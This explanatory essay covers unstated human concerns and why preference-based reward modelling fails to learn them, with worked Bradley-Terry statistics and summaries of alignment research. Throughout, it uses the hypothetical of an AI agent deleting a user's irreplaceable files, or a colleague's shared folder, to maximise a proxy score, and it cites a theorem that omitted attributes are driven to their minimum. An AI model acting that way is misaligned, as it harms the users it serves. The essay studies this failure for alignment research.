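# Unspoken human concerns that AI training signals rarely express or test

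## What people care about without saying so

A tacit concern is something a person cares about, or would care about if someone threatened or offered it, but seldom states. Such concerns are a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems largely on what people say, choose and approve of, and that data may not reflect a concern nobody voices.

Most things people care about without saying so are ordinary. Suppose a laptop owner tells an AI agent (a system that can operate software as well as talk) to "Delete old documents to free up space". *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses this request to test how well agents handle what users leave out, and points out that the request implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The owner also does not want the agent to empty a colleague's folder on a shared drive, or to delete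 a scanned will because it is nine years old. An agent that went only by the words would start with the largest old files, since deleting those frees the most space, and they could easily be irreplaceable.

### Three kinds of tacit concern

The laptop owner's exclusions are unstated constraints. These are limits on how a listener may carry out a request, and the speaker expects the listener to know them already. Someone who asks a friend to pick up milk on the way home expects the friend to pay for it. A parent who asks a babysitter to have the children in bed by eight does not want them frightened into it. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls such standards "background desiderata".

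A background condition is something people value that has so far existed without anyone choosing it. For example, people can cross a city among strangers who don't know their names, and a village is dark and quiet at night. Residents rarely mention these conditions until someone installs facial recognition cameras or builds a floodlit warehouse. Variety is probably another background condition, since hardly anyone would think to list an aversion to boredom among their values.

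For generations, whoever solved a famous mathematical problem had almost always found new ideas on the way, so mathematicians had little practical reason to say whether they wanted the solutions or the ideas. AI systems then began to produce solutions directly. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that the two goals now diverge. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding is indeed the true value, but that what counts as understanding has changed before. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, and later to computer-assisted proofs and to arguments too long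 for any one person to absorb. Both sides say they value understanding but disagree about what it is, a question mathematicians did not have to settle while solutions almost always brought new ideas.

An unprecedented option is a possible outcome that nobody has had the chance to accept or refuse. One example is a pill that safely replaced sleep. Couples might miss going to bed at the same time. Another is a household assistant that kept a perfect record of everything family members said to one another over forty years, and could settle any argument about who promised what. People may turn out to have strong preferences about such things, but they have had no occasion to express them or, in some cases, even to form them.

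### How close a concern is to speech

Concerns also differ in how easily people can put them into words, which matters at least as much to anyone trying to identify them.

Some concerns are known but unsaid. The laptop owner could say at once whether the agent may delete a half-written thesis. Other concerns are ones people could not have listed beforehand, but they object without hesitation when they see a result that violates them. Still others are not yet formed. A family asked about the forty-year record may not know what they want, and the answer they give a week later may depend a good deal on how the question was put to them.

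People have some concerns that they know about but haven't stated, and a plain question or a sensible guess from context can bring these out. They recognise other concerns only when they see them violated, so someone has to show them a real or imagined case. When a concern has not yet formed, asking about it partly creates the answer.

These degrees of tacitness do not match the three kinds one to one. People mostly know their unstated constraints but do not say them, and their preferences about unprecedented options are often unformed. But a person who has moved from a quiet village to a flat above a bar knows the value of quiet and will talk about it at length.

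AI agents have had trouble even with the easiest kind of unspoken concern, which people can state once they think about it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test covered this kind, since it included a scenario only if two independent experts agreed that its hidden requirement was an expectation people share and that an agent could discover it by looking around. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This score understates how well agents do in ordinary use, because the test kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and didn't let agents ask the user questions. The models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

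### Why people stay silent

Leaving out the obvious is part of speaking well. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative effort in which each party contributes what the shared purpose needs at that stage. Two of his maxims are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more than that. He meant them to cover joint work as well as conversation. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. If I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt, and I would find it odd to have to say that I don't want salt.

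Grice was less sure of the maxim against saying too much, since a speaker who breaks it might only be wasting time. But he suggested that surplus information can also mislead, because hearers assume there is some point to it. In another of his examples, someone who is asked how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark may be true, as it would be of most bank clerks, but saying it comes close to an accusation. Telling a babysitter not to lock the children in a cupboard would have the same effect, so parents don't say it.

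People can leave information unsaid only when the listener already has it. Grice thought that people learn the habits of cooperative conversation in childhood. An AI system learns about people differently, and experiments are needed to find out how much of their shared knowledge it has.

Grice's account covers things the speaker could have said but had good reason not to. John Searle argued that much of what we rely on was never in a form we could have said. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he used the term "the Background" for the capacities and know-how that let beliefs, desires and sentences apply to the world. His example is a diner who orders a steak with fried potatoes. The diner takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to the diner's house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the diner's pockets. Searle says that adding these restrictions could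 never make the order complete, because there is no limit to the number the diner would need and each added sentence could itself be misread.

Searle considered a rival explanation, which he credited to the philosopher François Recanati, though Recanati told him he did not hold it. On this view, a sentence has a definite meaning by itself, but words are vague and descriptions incomplete, and ordinary expectations fill in the rest. If someone tells us to "go cut that mountain", we understand the order and should ask how the speaker wants it cut. Searle thought this a powerful argument, but he answered that if incompleteness were the only problem, adding sentences should bring us closer to a complete order, and it doesn't, because each addition opens new gaps.

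That reply seems too strong as practical advice. A diner who adds "no nuts, I'm allergic" has removed a real danger, even if the word "nuts" brings in new ambiguities. Searle's argument does establish that the list has no end. In *The limits of expressibility*, Recanati (2002) pointed out that this conflicts with a principle Searle himself had defended in the 1960s, that whatever can be meant can be said. Recanati thinks the principle fails on its natural reading, because nobody can put the whole content of an utterance into a sentence. He also describes a weaker reading on which a speaker can always say outright what he had only hinted at, though the new sentence will depend on background assumptions like any other. For tacit concerns, this suggests a rule of thumb that people can state any particular constraint once someone has thought of it, but can never state them all.

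People often do not think of these concerns because the things they care about have never changed. Searle describes a visiting philosopher at Berkeley who sat through seminars on the Background unpersuaded until a small earthquake struck. The visitor then realised that he had never held a belief, or even a hypothesis, that the ground stays still. He had taken it for granted. Wittgenstein had written in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we fail to notice some things because they are "always before one's eyes". He was discussing language and the foundations of enquiry, but the remark also applies to clean air or a familiar street. People do not necessarily care about everything in the Background. We constantly rely on objects being solid, Searle's other stock example, but few of us would describe this as something we value. The tacit concerns described here are the part of the Background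 that people would mind losing.

### The game with dice

Wittgenstein gave a short example of an unstated exclusion. In a remark printed beside section 70 of the *Investigations*, someone says, "Shew the children a game." The other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein then asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

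It is hard to see how the speaker could have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he asked for a game. He would also have had to exclude knife-throwing, Russian roulette and every other unsuitable game, and nobody runs through such a list before speaking. Yet his objection is fair, because he really did not mean dice. Earlier in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses a man who says that his broom is in the corner. Asked whether he meant that the broomstick and the brush were there, one fixed in the other, the man would probably answer that he had not thought specially of either. A person can mean something without having each part of it in mind. In section 75, Wittgenstein suggests that a person's knowledge of what a game is is completely expressed in the explanations he could give, through examples, comparisons and cases he would hardly count as games. On this view, what the speaker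 meant by his order consists largely in how he would respond to particular cases, and a perfect transcript of his thoughts at that moment would not contain it.

Section 78 makes a related point by comparing knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. It would be surprising if someone knew the height and could not say it, but not if someone recognised a clarinet at once and could not describe its sound. Concerns that people recognise only when they are violated are similar, because people can know them without being able to put them into words.

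Sometimes the speaker has no settled answer, as might happen if the other person had taught the children poker, played for matchsticks. Wittgenstein holds that the concept of a game has no fixed boundary because nobody has drawn one, though we can draw one for a special purpose. If someone else drew a sharp line, he writes, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, "for I did not want to draw one at all". A speaker who now rules on poker is making a decision, even if he says "I didn't mean that". To an observer, this can look identical to a report of what he already meant. One rough test is whether the verdict is stable. Nearly every parent would reject the dice, on any day and however one asked, while verdicts on poker for matchsticks would probably vary.

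### How feedback-based training works

AI developers work mostly with verdicts of this kind. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train it on human or AI judgments of its outputs.

1. The model receives a request and produces two or more different outputs.
2. A judge, who may be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model, picks the better one.
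3. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a numerical score, so that the scores predict the judges' choices.
4. They then adjust the original model, which at this stage they call the policy, so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model.

The fitting in step 3 commonly relies on a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

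P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split among judges. A one-point lead for A predicts that judges will choose it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts about 88%. In step 4, developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Some methods merge the last two steps by training the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

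Besides using comparisons, developers write down principles and have an AI model judge outputs against them. For some tasks they use automatic checks, such as running tests on code or using a proof checker to confirm each step of a proof. These checks are dependable within their scope, but a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any mathematician learns something from it.

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values treats people's choices as their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers in the field and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in, which risks reducing complicated ideas to binary choices. They also describe researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges. Both practices can miss unspoken concerns, because a choice between two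 outputs records something a person expressed, and an AI judge takes an unspoken concern into account only if it has learned about that concern and applies it.

In work on this problem, a feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome, and its weight is how much it counts in the score. Suppose the agent clearing space on the laptop gets one point for each gigabyte freed and loses five for each file lost without a backup. Freeing 20 gigabytes but losing three such files scores 5 points. Freeing 8 gigabytes and losing nothing scores 8, so the careful clean-up scores higher. If the weight on lost files were zero, the careless clean-up would score higher, by 20 to 8. Real reward models are neural networks and contain no explicit list of features and weights, but researchers often reason with the simplified version because it shows clearly what counts and what does not.

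The score is the objective a system has actually received or learned, and it is a proxy for what people care about. When the loss of irreplaceable files has no effective weight in that proxy, it is an omitted concern. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now encounters. For example, an agent might learn to clear disks on office computers that copy every file to a server overnight, then receive the same request from a student whose laptop has no backup.

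## Why feedback leaves some concerns unlearned

When a rater picks one of two outputs, the choice carries information only about how the two differ. Suppose the laptop agent offers two clean-ups and both leave the owner's thesis alone. The owner may prefer the one that frees more space, but a developer cannot learn how much the thesis matters from this preference, or from any number of choices like it.

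### How a shared feature cancels

The simplified score from the laptop example makes this exact. Write φ(A) for the list of output A's features and w for the list of weights. A's score is w·φ(A), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The Bradley–Terry formula then reads

P(A over B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))) = σ(w·Δφ),

where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z), as before, and Δφ for the difference between the two lists of features. If a feature has the same value in both outputs, its entry in Δφ is zero, and zero times any weight is zero. The weight has cancelled. It could be 0 or 10,000 and the formula would predict the same choice.

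To fit the model, developers look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. How firmly the choices fix those weights depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values. Statisticians measure this with the information matrix, which for this model is

I(w) = Σ p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ.

The sum runs over all the pairs, p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A, and ΔφΔφᵀ is a table of the products of every two entries of Δφ. Inverting the matrix gives approximate variances for the fitted weights, whose square roots are the standard errors.

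The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly, and it falls towards zero as they approach agreement. The other factor depends on which features differed. For any combined change v in the weights, such as raising one and lowering another, the information about v is Σ p(1 − p)(v·Δφ)², which is zero exactly when v·Δφ is zero in every pair. Adding any multiple of v to the weights then leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Such a v is a zero direction of the matrix, and a weight that changes along it is an unidentified weight, meaning that the data fit equally well at many values of it.

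### A hundred pairs about usefulness

Let u be the usefulness of a clean-up in points, and let k be 1 if the user's other files survive and 0 if they don't. Suppose the raters' true weights are 1 for u and 10 for k, so keeping the files is worth ten points of usefulness. The developer collects 100 pairs of clean-ups. In each pair, one clean-up is one point more useful than the other, and both preserve the user's other files.

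Every pair has Δu = 1 and Δk = 0. Raters choose the more useful clean-up with probability σ(1), about 73%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.197. Over 100 pairs, the information matrix has 19.7 in the usefulness entry and zeros elsewhere. The standard error on w_u is 1/√19.7, or about 0.23, so the developer learns the weight on usefulness fairly well. The weight on the files, w_k, is unidentified. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error on w_u would shrink to about 0.007, but w_k would still be unidentified.

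Software still has to return a value for w_k. Developers commonly add a penalty on large weights, such as the sum of their squares, to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. Moving w_k away from zero increases this penalty without improving the fit, so the fitted value is exactly 0.

Now the agent finds a clean-up worth four points that destroys the user's other files, and another worth three points that keeps them. The fitted reward model scores the first about 4 and the second about 3, but their true values are 4 and 13. The model predicts that roughly 73% of raters would pick the destructive clean-up, when only about one in 8,000 would. This error occurs even though the raters answered honestly and the fitted weights describe their 100 answers well.

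### Learning that people care, but not how much

Testing k can still leave the weight poorly estimated. Suppose the developer builds 100 new pairs of clean-ups that are equally useful, with the files surviving in only one of each pair. A rater picks the clean-up that keeps the files with probability σ(10), about 99.995%. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.000045 per pair, or 0.0045 over all 100 pairs. The standard error is therefore about 15, while the true weight is 10.

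All 100 raters will almost certainly agree. When they do, the fit keeps improving as w_k grows, so without a penalty on large weights there is no best finite value. The developer can still rule out small values, because if w_k were 3.5, all 100 raters would agree only about 5% of the time. At 5 they would agree about half the time, and at 10 or 50 nearly always. The developer can therefore conclude that people want their files to survive and that the weight is probably above 3.5, but can't tell whether it is 5 or 50.

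With a penalty, the fit produces a definite number despite this uncertainty. The fitted weight is about 3.4 if the penalty is half the squared weight, and about 5.2 if the penalty is ten times weaker, although the raters' answers are the same. A reward model with a weight of 3.4 would pass every test in which only the files are at stake. But it would also favor giving up the files for four extra points of usefulness, which almost no rater would accept.

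To learn the size of a weight, developers need trade-offs that people find hard. If one clean-up keeps the files and the other is ten points more useful, these raters split evenly, so p(1 − p) reaches its maximum. Adding a hundred such pairs to the original hundred about usefulness cuts the standard error on w_k from 15 to about 2.3. Most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about w_u. The estimated ratio w_k/w_u, which determines the agent's choices, is 10, with a standard error of about 0.2.

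But a developer has to know roughly where raters would split evenly before building the pairs. If the rival clean-up is only three points more useful, 99.9% of raters still choose the files and the pairs reveal little. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) adapts to human feedback a statistical method for choosing informative questions. Its procedure calculates how often to ask people each candidate question so that the model learns as much as possible from a limited number of answers. This can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to find hard trade-offs. But the procedure has to start from a list of candidates, and if the files survive in every one, no allocation of questions will reveal how much raters value the files.

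For the concerns described in the previous section, this means that the more firmly people agree on a preference, the less a developer can learn about its strength from a direct comparison. Nearly everyone would reject gambling with dice as a children's game, so a developer who asked about it would learn at once which option people prefer, but very little else.

The argument so far assumes that an exchange rate exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. Someone might sincerely refuse to trade the only photographs of a dead parent for any number of gigabytes. A rule that forbids deleting the photographs would describe that person better than any value of w_k. For the laptop's ordinary files, assuming an exchange rate seems good enough, since people delete old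 files to free up space every day.

### Features that move together, and differences nobody sees

Even if a feature varies across the pairs, its weight can't be identified if it always varies along with another feature. Suppose that in every pair, one clean-up leaves the folders tidy and ends with a friendly summary, and the other does neither. The raters care about the folders, with a true weight of 2, and not at all about the summary. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions for these pairs, so weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. A penalty on squared weights gives each feature a weight of about 1. The reward model then gives the same score to scrambled folders with a friendly summary and tidy folders without one, although 88% of raters would choose the tidy folders.

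*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example from a dataset called Community Alignment, in which a response that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. The annotators were probably rejecting these responses for being off topic. When the researchers read the responses, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Three-quarters of the annotators also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes indifference to the environment a less likely explanation. A reward model fitted to these choices could learn to mark down sustainability itself, even on questions where it matters.

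The same researchers found a pattern closer to the laptop owner's problem in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points and penalised uncertainty or deflection by 14 points. Many of those preferences were sensible, because a needless question wastes the user's time. But a model could learn from them to avoid asking questions in general, including whether anything in the folder still matters.

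One remedy for entangled features is to ask people for reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes asking people which features of an example they like, as well as which example is better. A rater who says "the folders, I didn't notice the summary" makes it possible to weight those two features separately, which no number of further choices from those pairs could do. This works well for concerns that people can put into words, but helps less when a rater knows only that something about an output is wrong.

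Differences that raters cannot see cause a worse problem. Suppose the agent writes a report of each clean-up and the raters judge only the reports. Take 100 pairs of clean-ups in which the reports look equally good, but one clean-up in each pair deleted the user's files and its report doesn't mention it. The raters will split about evenly. A developer who later checks the disks, records k correctly and fits the model will get a w_k near 0 with a standard error of 0.2. In the earlier example, the wide standard error at least showed the developer that the question was open. Here the standard error is small even though the estimate is wrong, and more data from the same raters will shrink it further without correcting the estimate.

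A reward model that reads only the reports is limited in much the same way as the raters. Unless a report contains some trace that files were lost, the model's features don't include whether the files survived, so no choice of weights can make the score depend on it.

A concern may also be visible and tested, yet come up so rarely that getting it wrong hardly affects the average fit. Fit is usually measured by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If one pair in 10,000 involves lost files, a reward model that treats this pair as a coin toss has a loss of about 0.69 on it, which adds only 0.00007 to the average over all pairs. A slightly better guess about how much raters like bullet points would easily lower the average by more than that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make this argument about self-driving cars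 that learn by imitating human drivers. One model may predict more accurately how people drift within a wide lane, while another responds better to rare hazards. The first can have the lower average error even though it is far more dangerous. They point out that this failure can persist even with no estimation error, because the training objective itself gives the hazards too little weight.

### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

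Larger or more careful datasets may not close these gaps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. They described the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each move a number, and the value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. The researchers then asked which reward functions would produce exactly the same data.

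In the most favourable case studied, people compare every possible stretch of events with every other, however short, and make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. Unlimited data of this kind determine the reward for every move that can occur in the environment where people made the comparisons, but do not constrain the reward for moves that cannot occur there. This gap matters once someone builds a tool that makes such a move possible, such as a pill that replaces sleep.

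If people compare only whole runs from the start, their comparisons leave the reward undetermined in two more ways. The reward can take any value for moves the agent could never reach from its starting point. It can also vary by what the literature calls potential shaping, which gives each state a bonus that the agent gains on entering and loses on leaving. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, except for the bonus at the starting state. If all starting states have the same bonus, every run's total shifts by the same amount, so comparisons between runs don't change.

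The results also explain why unanimous raters were so uninformative. Skalse and colleagues found that raters who err at random reveal more than raters who always choose the better option. If people err more often when two options are close in value, their error rate shows how far apart the options are, whereas perfectly consistent choices show only which is better. The researchers warn that this advantage depends heavily on the errors following an exact pattern, which real people are unlikely to match.

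Much of this ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. A developer doesn't need to know which reward function is true if all the ones that fit the data lead to the same behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues show that they do for most kinds of data they studied. In the laptop example, the value of w_k makes no difference as long as the agent can't destroy the files.

The guarantee disappears when the agent moves to a new environment. If the states it can now reach are very different, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning method's tendencies. For some kinds of data, a smaller change is enough. For example, a system may have learned from an expert's demonstrations, and some actions may now lead to different results. The researchers proved that for any values assigned to those actions, there is a reward function that has those values and still fits every demonstration.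 This second result doesn't apply to comparisons between courses of events, because they let people judge each outcome directly, but the first result still does.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that if a designer communicates preferences in a message of a fixed number of bits, the resulting proxy cannot contain more than that many bits of information about the true preferences. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, and much less if it was easy to predict. Any further information a reward model contains about what people want must have come from somewhere other than those choices.

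### What fills the gap in a neural network

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on comparisons. The language model has already been through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, so it already associates words like "thesis" and "lost" with distress. When the comparisons don't test a concern, the weight the reward model gives that concern, or whatever plays that part inside the network, in practice comes largely from pretraining. It isn't automatically zero, but stays close to where pretraining left it or shifts as a side effect of learning other things.

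Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much a reward model retains from the pretrained model it is built on. They tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Half of the 54 versions of the question asked for something good, and half asked for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever". When the question asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for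 something bad. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one gave its top scores to forms of "Freedom" and the other to forms of "Love".

The researchers then found the same difference in the original language models, before they were turned into reward models. To see whether training removes it, they built reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to bring the two families close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

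One-word answers to grand questions are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues did not check how thoroughly their comparisons covered freedom and love. The gap may have lasted because few comparisons were relevant to it, as the linear model would predict, or because pretraining is hard to overwrite even with relevant comparisons. Either way, two developers can collect the same feedback and end up with models that have different values where that feedback is sparse.

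Pretraining affects the final system a second time, through the penalty on drifting from the starting model. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the result:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

The trained system's chance of giving output y to request x is the starting model's chance multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward r. β sets how strongly the reward counts. If two outputs earn the same reward, the trained system produces them in the same proportion as the starting model did. So if a reward model doesn't account for lost files, the agent may still avoid losing them because of habits it acquired in pretraining, provided destructive clean-ups don't earn more reward for usefulness.

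This makes the outlook for neural networks better than the worked example suggests, but less predictable. A model that has read thousands of accounts of lost dissertations may well place a high value on backups, even if no rater ever compared a clean-up that kept them with one that deleted them. It may do worse with concerns that people rarely write down because they seem obvious. In both cases, the developer's comparisons cannot confirm that the model gives the concern the right value.

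### What audits of feedback data find

Several groups have examined which values feedback datasets contain. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, drew up a list of seven broad values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand. Information seeking was the main value in 37% of them, wisdom or knowledge in 31%, well-being and peace in 6%, and justice together with human and animal rights in 3%. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In one of those two, which consists of answers to factual questions, justice and rights made up 0.04%.

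The labels mostly reflect what a conversation is about, so they don't show that the data teach models to value information over justice. A question about where to get a flu vaccination falls under information seeking, and one about how to buy a slave falls under justice and rights. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the responses that annotators chose and the ones they rejected. Wisdom made up 33.84% of the chosen responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones. If both responses in a pair nearly always have the same label, the annotator's choice reveals nothing about how much weight that value deserves. The totals can't prove that the labels match within each pair, since differences in opposite directions could balance out. Still, the low share for justice mainly means that the conversations seldom raised it. The classifier that assigned the labels was also right only about 84% of the time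 when the researchers checked a sample of 500.

Movva and colleagues audit how the two responses in each pair differ. They call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences, and they call the differences that predict which response won its expressed preferences. They note that a dataset cannot measure a preference about tradition if both responses in every pair are equally secular or traditional. Real datasets have such gaps, which correspond to zero directions of the information matrix.

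Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the difference from a few of 32 possible features.
2. A language model looks at examples where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep only descriptions that hold up on fresh pairs.
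3. They estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the length of the two responses held constant.

The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. Predicting the choices from the features alone achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On the public comparison site LMArena, responses with headings, lists and bold type were 19 points more likely to win, and refusals were 31 points less likely. Many of those refusals had been correct responses to toxic requests. After the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of the relevant pairs, the score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. An audit can therefore find a bad preference in the data and help repair it.

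The audit also found that what a dataset can measure depends largely on how developers generate the responses. For two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, developers gave people the same instruction to start conversations that touched on their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, the developers asked a single model to write four responses reflecting diverse values. These differed in substance, for instance in whether they raised social justice or the environment. A rater with strong views on the environment could have expressed them in Community Alignment but would have had little chance to in PRISM.

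Before paying for any judgments, a developer can use this method to check whether responses differ on a concern that matters, but the developer has to think of the concern. The method lists only differences that are present in the responses, so it omits any concern on which they never vary. Thirty-two features are also too few to catch something that happens in one pair in 10,000. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead extracts from a dataset a short list of written principles that allow a language model to reconstruct the annotators' choices. It has the same limit, because a principle that would not change any of the recorded choices does not help reconstruct them.

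Conversation records have different gaps. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied a sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment and used a Claude model to list the user's and the AI's values. To protect privacy, they counted a user's value only if the user had stated it. If someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion said that the event should strengthen family bonds, the researchers would have counted that value. They would not have counted an unstated wish that poorer relatives be able to afford the reunion.

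In 54.9% of these conversations, the user stated no value. The ten values users stated most often were authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, directness, thoroughness, clear communication, accuracy, simplicity and precision. All ten could describe a well-written document, and authenticity came up most in marketing copy, fiction and job applications. These users were asking for help with writing and other tasks and said what would make the result good, so the ranking doesn't show that they cared more about directness than about their health or privacy.

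Huang and colleagues also found that Claude's own values mostly stayed implicit in routine, supportive exchanges. Claude stated principles such as intellectual honesty and harm prevention more often when it resisted what a user wanted or tried to reframe it, and strong resistance occurred in only 3% of conversations. The researchers suggest that challenges lead Claude to state its principles. They did not test whether the same is true of users, but it would fit how people mention wanting quiet only after they move in above a bar. If users do behave this way, a record of untroubled conversations will under-represent the concerns that nothing in those conversations threatened.

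An audit of expressed values therefore cannot distinguish a concern people lack from one the data never tested, because both are either missing from the results or show an effect near zero. It also cannot measure how much a nearly unanimous concern matters. If the true weight were 5, the files would win 99.3% of comparisons in which nothing else differed, and if it were 50, they would win practically all of them, so the two win rates would be almost the same.

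### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Researchers could guard against these problems by saying which values they hope to capture before they collect choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 alignment papers by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, suggests that few do. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They used preferences as a stand-in for values in 82% and started from principles in 9%. They treated values as measurable in 90% and as unchanging in 53%. Only 29 papers reported how many people supplied the judgments.

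These percentages probably overstate the pattern for alignment research as a whole. The reviewers started with four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, then collected later papers that cited them up to 2024, favouring the most cited, so the sample was bound to lean towards preferences. Classifying the papers also required judgment. Two reviewers read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles. The broad finding still seems reliable, at least for the research that produced today's feedback methods.

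Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that developers replace the single objective and single body of data with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark. For the laptop agent, one requirement might cover how much space it frees and another whether files without a backup survive, with test cases that put those files at real risk. Once the agent frees enough space, freeing more earns no credit and cannot make up for losing a file. This addresses rarity directly because developers can write as many test cases as they like for a situation that seldom arises in ordinary use.

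The developer can also hold some requirements back from training, to test whether good behaviour extends to requirements the system was not trained on. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, the simplest version of this test needs about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 test cases to estimate the gap in performance between old and new requirements to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only if the new requirements come from the same source as the ones used in training. If nobody involved thinks of shared drives, neither set will cover them, and the agent can pass every test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions as an open problem.

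## How optimisation turns an omitted concern into a loss

A person who doesn't care about a neighbour's bicycle will usually leave it alone, because moving it takes effort and brings no benefit. An agent that puts no weight on the laptop owner's thesis may leave it alone too, as long as there is enough junk to delete. But if the agent is still looking for space when the junk is gone, it can free another 12 gigabytes by deleting the thesis folder, without losing any points.

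The neighbour considers only a few actions, and hardly any of them involve the bicycle. A strong optimiser compares a huge number of actions and takes the one with the highest score. That action tends to use up anything useful that the objective doesn't protect. *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

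### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this intuition into a mathematical model with four parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility rises with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which states are possible. Every attribute uses up some of a shared resource, such as money or attention, so more of one eventually means less of another.
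- Each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.
- The agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. It moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound. To prove this, suppose the world settled while some omitted attribute was still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared resource without changing the proxy. The agent could then use the freed resource to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy, so the agent would not have stopped there.

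In the proof, the omitted attribute falls because it uses resources that could raise the score, not because the agent is averse to it. The theorem doesn't establish that the final state is bad, since people might gain more from the other attributes than they lose from this one.

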